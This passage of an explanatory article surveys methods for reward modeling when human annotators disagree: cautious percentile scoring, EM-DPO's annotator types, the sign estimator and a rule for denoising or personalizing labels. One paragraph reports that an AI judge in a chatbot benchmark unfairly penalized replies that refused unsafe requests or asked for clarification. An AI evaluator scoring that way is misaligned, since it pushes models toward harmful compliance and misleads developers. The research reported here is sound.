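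A developer can also use the spread to choose more cautiously. A reply that complies with a harmful request looks good to people judging helpfulness and bad to those judging harmlessness, so it should have a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range instead of the mean. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the harmful reply fell from 32% to 13% in the version with a list of scores, and from 31% to 20% in the other. The standard model's share was 25%, slightly better than either version scored by the mean, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed at 66% in the first version and fell from 68% to 66% in the second.

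Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a spread of scores to identify pairs on which people disagree, using every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen disputed pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Standard reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49, and the new models improved on them by 0.16. That would put the new models at about 0.65 at most, so they still missed many disputed pairs.

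Such a model can still help find pairs that deserve a closer look. When the researchers applied their approach to a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare chatbots, it found prompts on which the judge unfairly penalized a chatbot for refusing an unsafe request or asking what the user meant.

### Why the spread doesn't reveal its cause

Suppose a model estimates a reply's value with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone might value the reply equally but make errors of that size when judging it, or people might hold stable opinions that vary by that amount across the population. With one anonymous vote per person, both populations give the same win rates against every other reply, so the model learns the same spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both judging errors and differences of opinion as hidden context, so they did not design their method to separate the two.

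The effect of cautious scoring depends on what causes the spread in scores. In the example of the long reply that is hard to judge, the 1st percentile is about −7.3 for the long reply, compared with 0.6 for the better short reply. Cautious scoring would reject the reply that everyone values most just because it is hard to judge. If the spread came from real differences in taste, the same penalty would protect people who strongly dislike the long reply.

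An even vote also gives no information about the spread, because the formula gives 50% for any two replies with the same mean, whatever their standard deviations. The model has to learn the spread from comparisons with clearly better or worse replies, or infer it from similar text. The formula also assumes that the scores of A and B vary independently, which is unlikely for the replies to the panicking user.

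Asking people the same question twice would help to separate noise and changing tastes from stable differences between people.

### Sorting annotators into types

EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, looks for those stable differences. It assumes that a limited number of types of annotator exist, without knowing who belongs to which, and trains a separate language model for each. The developer has to choose the number of types. Training then alternates between two steps:

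1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of belonging to each type. This is proportional to the type's share of the population multiplied by the probabilities that the type's model gives to all of the annotator's choices.
2. Update each type's share, and train its model on everyone's comparisons, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to it.

The steps repeat, so the models and the sorting improve each other. Each annotator has a probability of belonging to each type, which is updated with each repetition. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to the blunt type contributes 70% of their weight to that type's model.

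One comparison is weak evidence of an annotator's type. Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator makes a choice that has a 60% probability under the first type's model and 40% under the second's. The annotator then has a 60% chance of belonging to the first type. Five such choices raise this to 88%, and ten raise it to 98%. If each annotator compares only one pair of replies, the method can fail entirely, because two opposite types can produce an even vote on every pair. EM-DPO therefore needs either several labels from each annotator or a choice among at least three replies.

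The gains so far are modest. In the simulated test with three personality types, choosing among three phrases instead of two closed only a small part of the gap to models trained with each person's true type.

EM-DPO treats all variation within a type as logistic noise, so nearly equal scores could mean that the type's members are indifferent or that they are careless. Giving such a type its own chatbot would be harmless if its members were indifferent, but it would poorly serve careless members who had real preferences.

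When the developer doesn't know a user's type, Chidambaram and colleagues propose combining the separate models into one that minimizes the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own best model. In the earlier example, half the users prefer A by 1 and half prefer B by 10. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the combined model would write B about 91% of the time, and each group's regret would be 0.91. Always writing B would give a regret of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, with a slightly higher average utility of 5 instead of 4.6.

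If one type of annotator chooses ten times as precisely as another but has equally strong preferences, its preferences will seem ten times as strong, and the combined model will give them too much weight.

### The sign estimator

A developer who only wants the population's average preference may not need to sort annotators into types. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a training method that counts only how many votes the scores predict correctly, so it favors scores that rank the majority's choice higher in each pair. Standard training instead fits the scores to the size of each vote share, so it distinguishes 55% from 95%.

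This recovers the order of the replies by average utility if tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person whose preference for A over B is stronger than average by some amount, someone else's is weaker by the same amount. If the average gap in utility is zero, equal numbers of people prefer A and B, so the vote is even. Raising everyone's utility for A then pushes A's share of the vote above 50%, so the majority always prefers the reply with the higher average.

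The method recovers the order of the utilities but not the size of the gaps between them. When utility is a weighted sum of known features, and those features vary enough, it recovers the average weights up to a common scale. Knowing the weights up to scale is enough for training, because multiplying every score by the same number has the same effect as changing the penalty λ.

Standard training can get the order wrong even when tastes are symmetric, because it gives less weight to people who choose consistently. Aouad and colleagues show that, if differences in features follow a normal distribution, a person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs of replies, where p is their chance of picking the first. Someone who picks their favourite 99% of the time has about one twenty-fifth the weight of someone who chooses at random.

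The sign estimator also puts X first in the earlier case of replies X, Y and Z, where standard training wrongly ranked Y first. It gets this right even though tastes weren't symmetric, because the majority happened to agree with the average on every pair.

When the majority and the average disagree, the sign estimator follows the majority. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a population in which 70% slightly prefer one option, by a utility difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard training picks the majority's option even though its average utility is lower. With logistic choices, that option gets at least 51% of the vote, so the sign estimator would pick it too. Their symmetry assumption rules out cases like this one, in which a minority cares much more than the majority, but one can't tell from anonymous votes whether the assumption holds.

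The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model prompted with a summary of a real person's answers to a long survey, and it gave its probability of preferring each reply in 43,834 pairs. They fitted feature weights to each simulated person, which were not symmetric, and tried to recover the average weights from individual votes. With 200,000 training comparisons, the weights from standard training were at an angle of 63° to the average and disagreed with the average preference on about 13% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced these errors to 41° and under 8%.

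An error of 41° is still large, since weights unrelated to the true average would be about 90° off. But the method did better than a related approach that sorts people into types, even though the method ignored who had given which answer. The type-based approach improved on standard training with two types but got worse with three or five, possibly because each type then had too little data.

According to the ICML 2026 summary of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences more accurately than standard training and several group-based methods in tests that included real human feedback. Real datasets contain votes rather than utilities, so tests on them can show that a method predicts votes better, but not that it recovers the average preference.

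The method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error can take eight times as much data. Counting correct predictions also provides no useful gradient for training, so the researchers replace the count with a smooth curve that they gradually make steeper.

### Denoise, personalize or ask again

None of these methods tells a developer which one a particular pair needs. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule based on the share of non-binary responses, α, and persistent disagreement, τ. In their simulations, both cut-offs are 0.15:

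- If α is above 0.15, ask further questions or abstain.
- If α is at most 0.15 and τ is above 0.15, personalize.
- If both are at most 0.15, treat the variation as noise and get cleaner labels.

When the vote is evenly split, a τ of 0.15 corresponds to two equal camps whose members pick their camp's favourite about 69% of the time. Two people would then disagree 7.5 percentage points more often than one person asked twice would give different answers.

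The rule gives sensible results for simple groups. If everyone picks A 70% of the time, the result is to denoise, and if 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B, the result is to personalize. The rule works less well on mixtures. When 40% always pick A and the rest are indifferent, α is 0.6 and the result is to ask again, although A is at least as good as B for everyone. When 30% firmly want A, 30% firmly want B and 40% are indifferent, the result is also to ask again, because the rule checks α before it looks for opposing camps, even though they make up most of this group.

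Carelessness can also make camps hard to detect. If the members of two equal, firm camps click at random on 65% of questions, τ falls to about 0.12, and a developer following the rule would denoise the labels. This is a reasonable first step, as long as the developer applies the rule again to the cleaner labels.

The synthetic test used 360 pairs, 120 for each action. Each of τ and α was 0.35 when it was the reason for the action and 0.02 otherwise. Each pair had 512 ordinary answers, between 2 and 64 repeated questions, and the same number of answers with a tie option. The rule based on votes alone did no better than chance because it always returned "denoise".

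These values are fairly far from the cut-offs, but τ is hard to estimate. On a pair with an even vote, 16 repeated questions would miss a τ of 0.35 about a quarter of the time. Even with 64 questions, a pair with a τ of only 0.02 would appear to need personalization about one time in six. By contrast, 16 answers with a tie option would identify an α of 0.35 about 95% of the time.

A developer can also collect both kinds of evidence by asking each person twice with the tie option available. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this identifies τ, α and how much people vary in their tendency to give a non-binary response. An α of 0.3 could mean that 30% of people always report a tie or that everybody does so 30% of the time, and one answer per person can't distinguish the two. Someone who reports a tie both times may well be indifferent, while someone who reports a tie once and then picks A may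 have a weak preference that they don't always notice.
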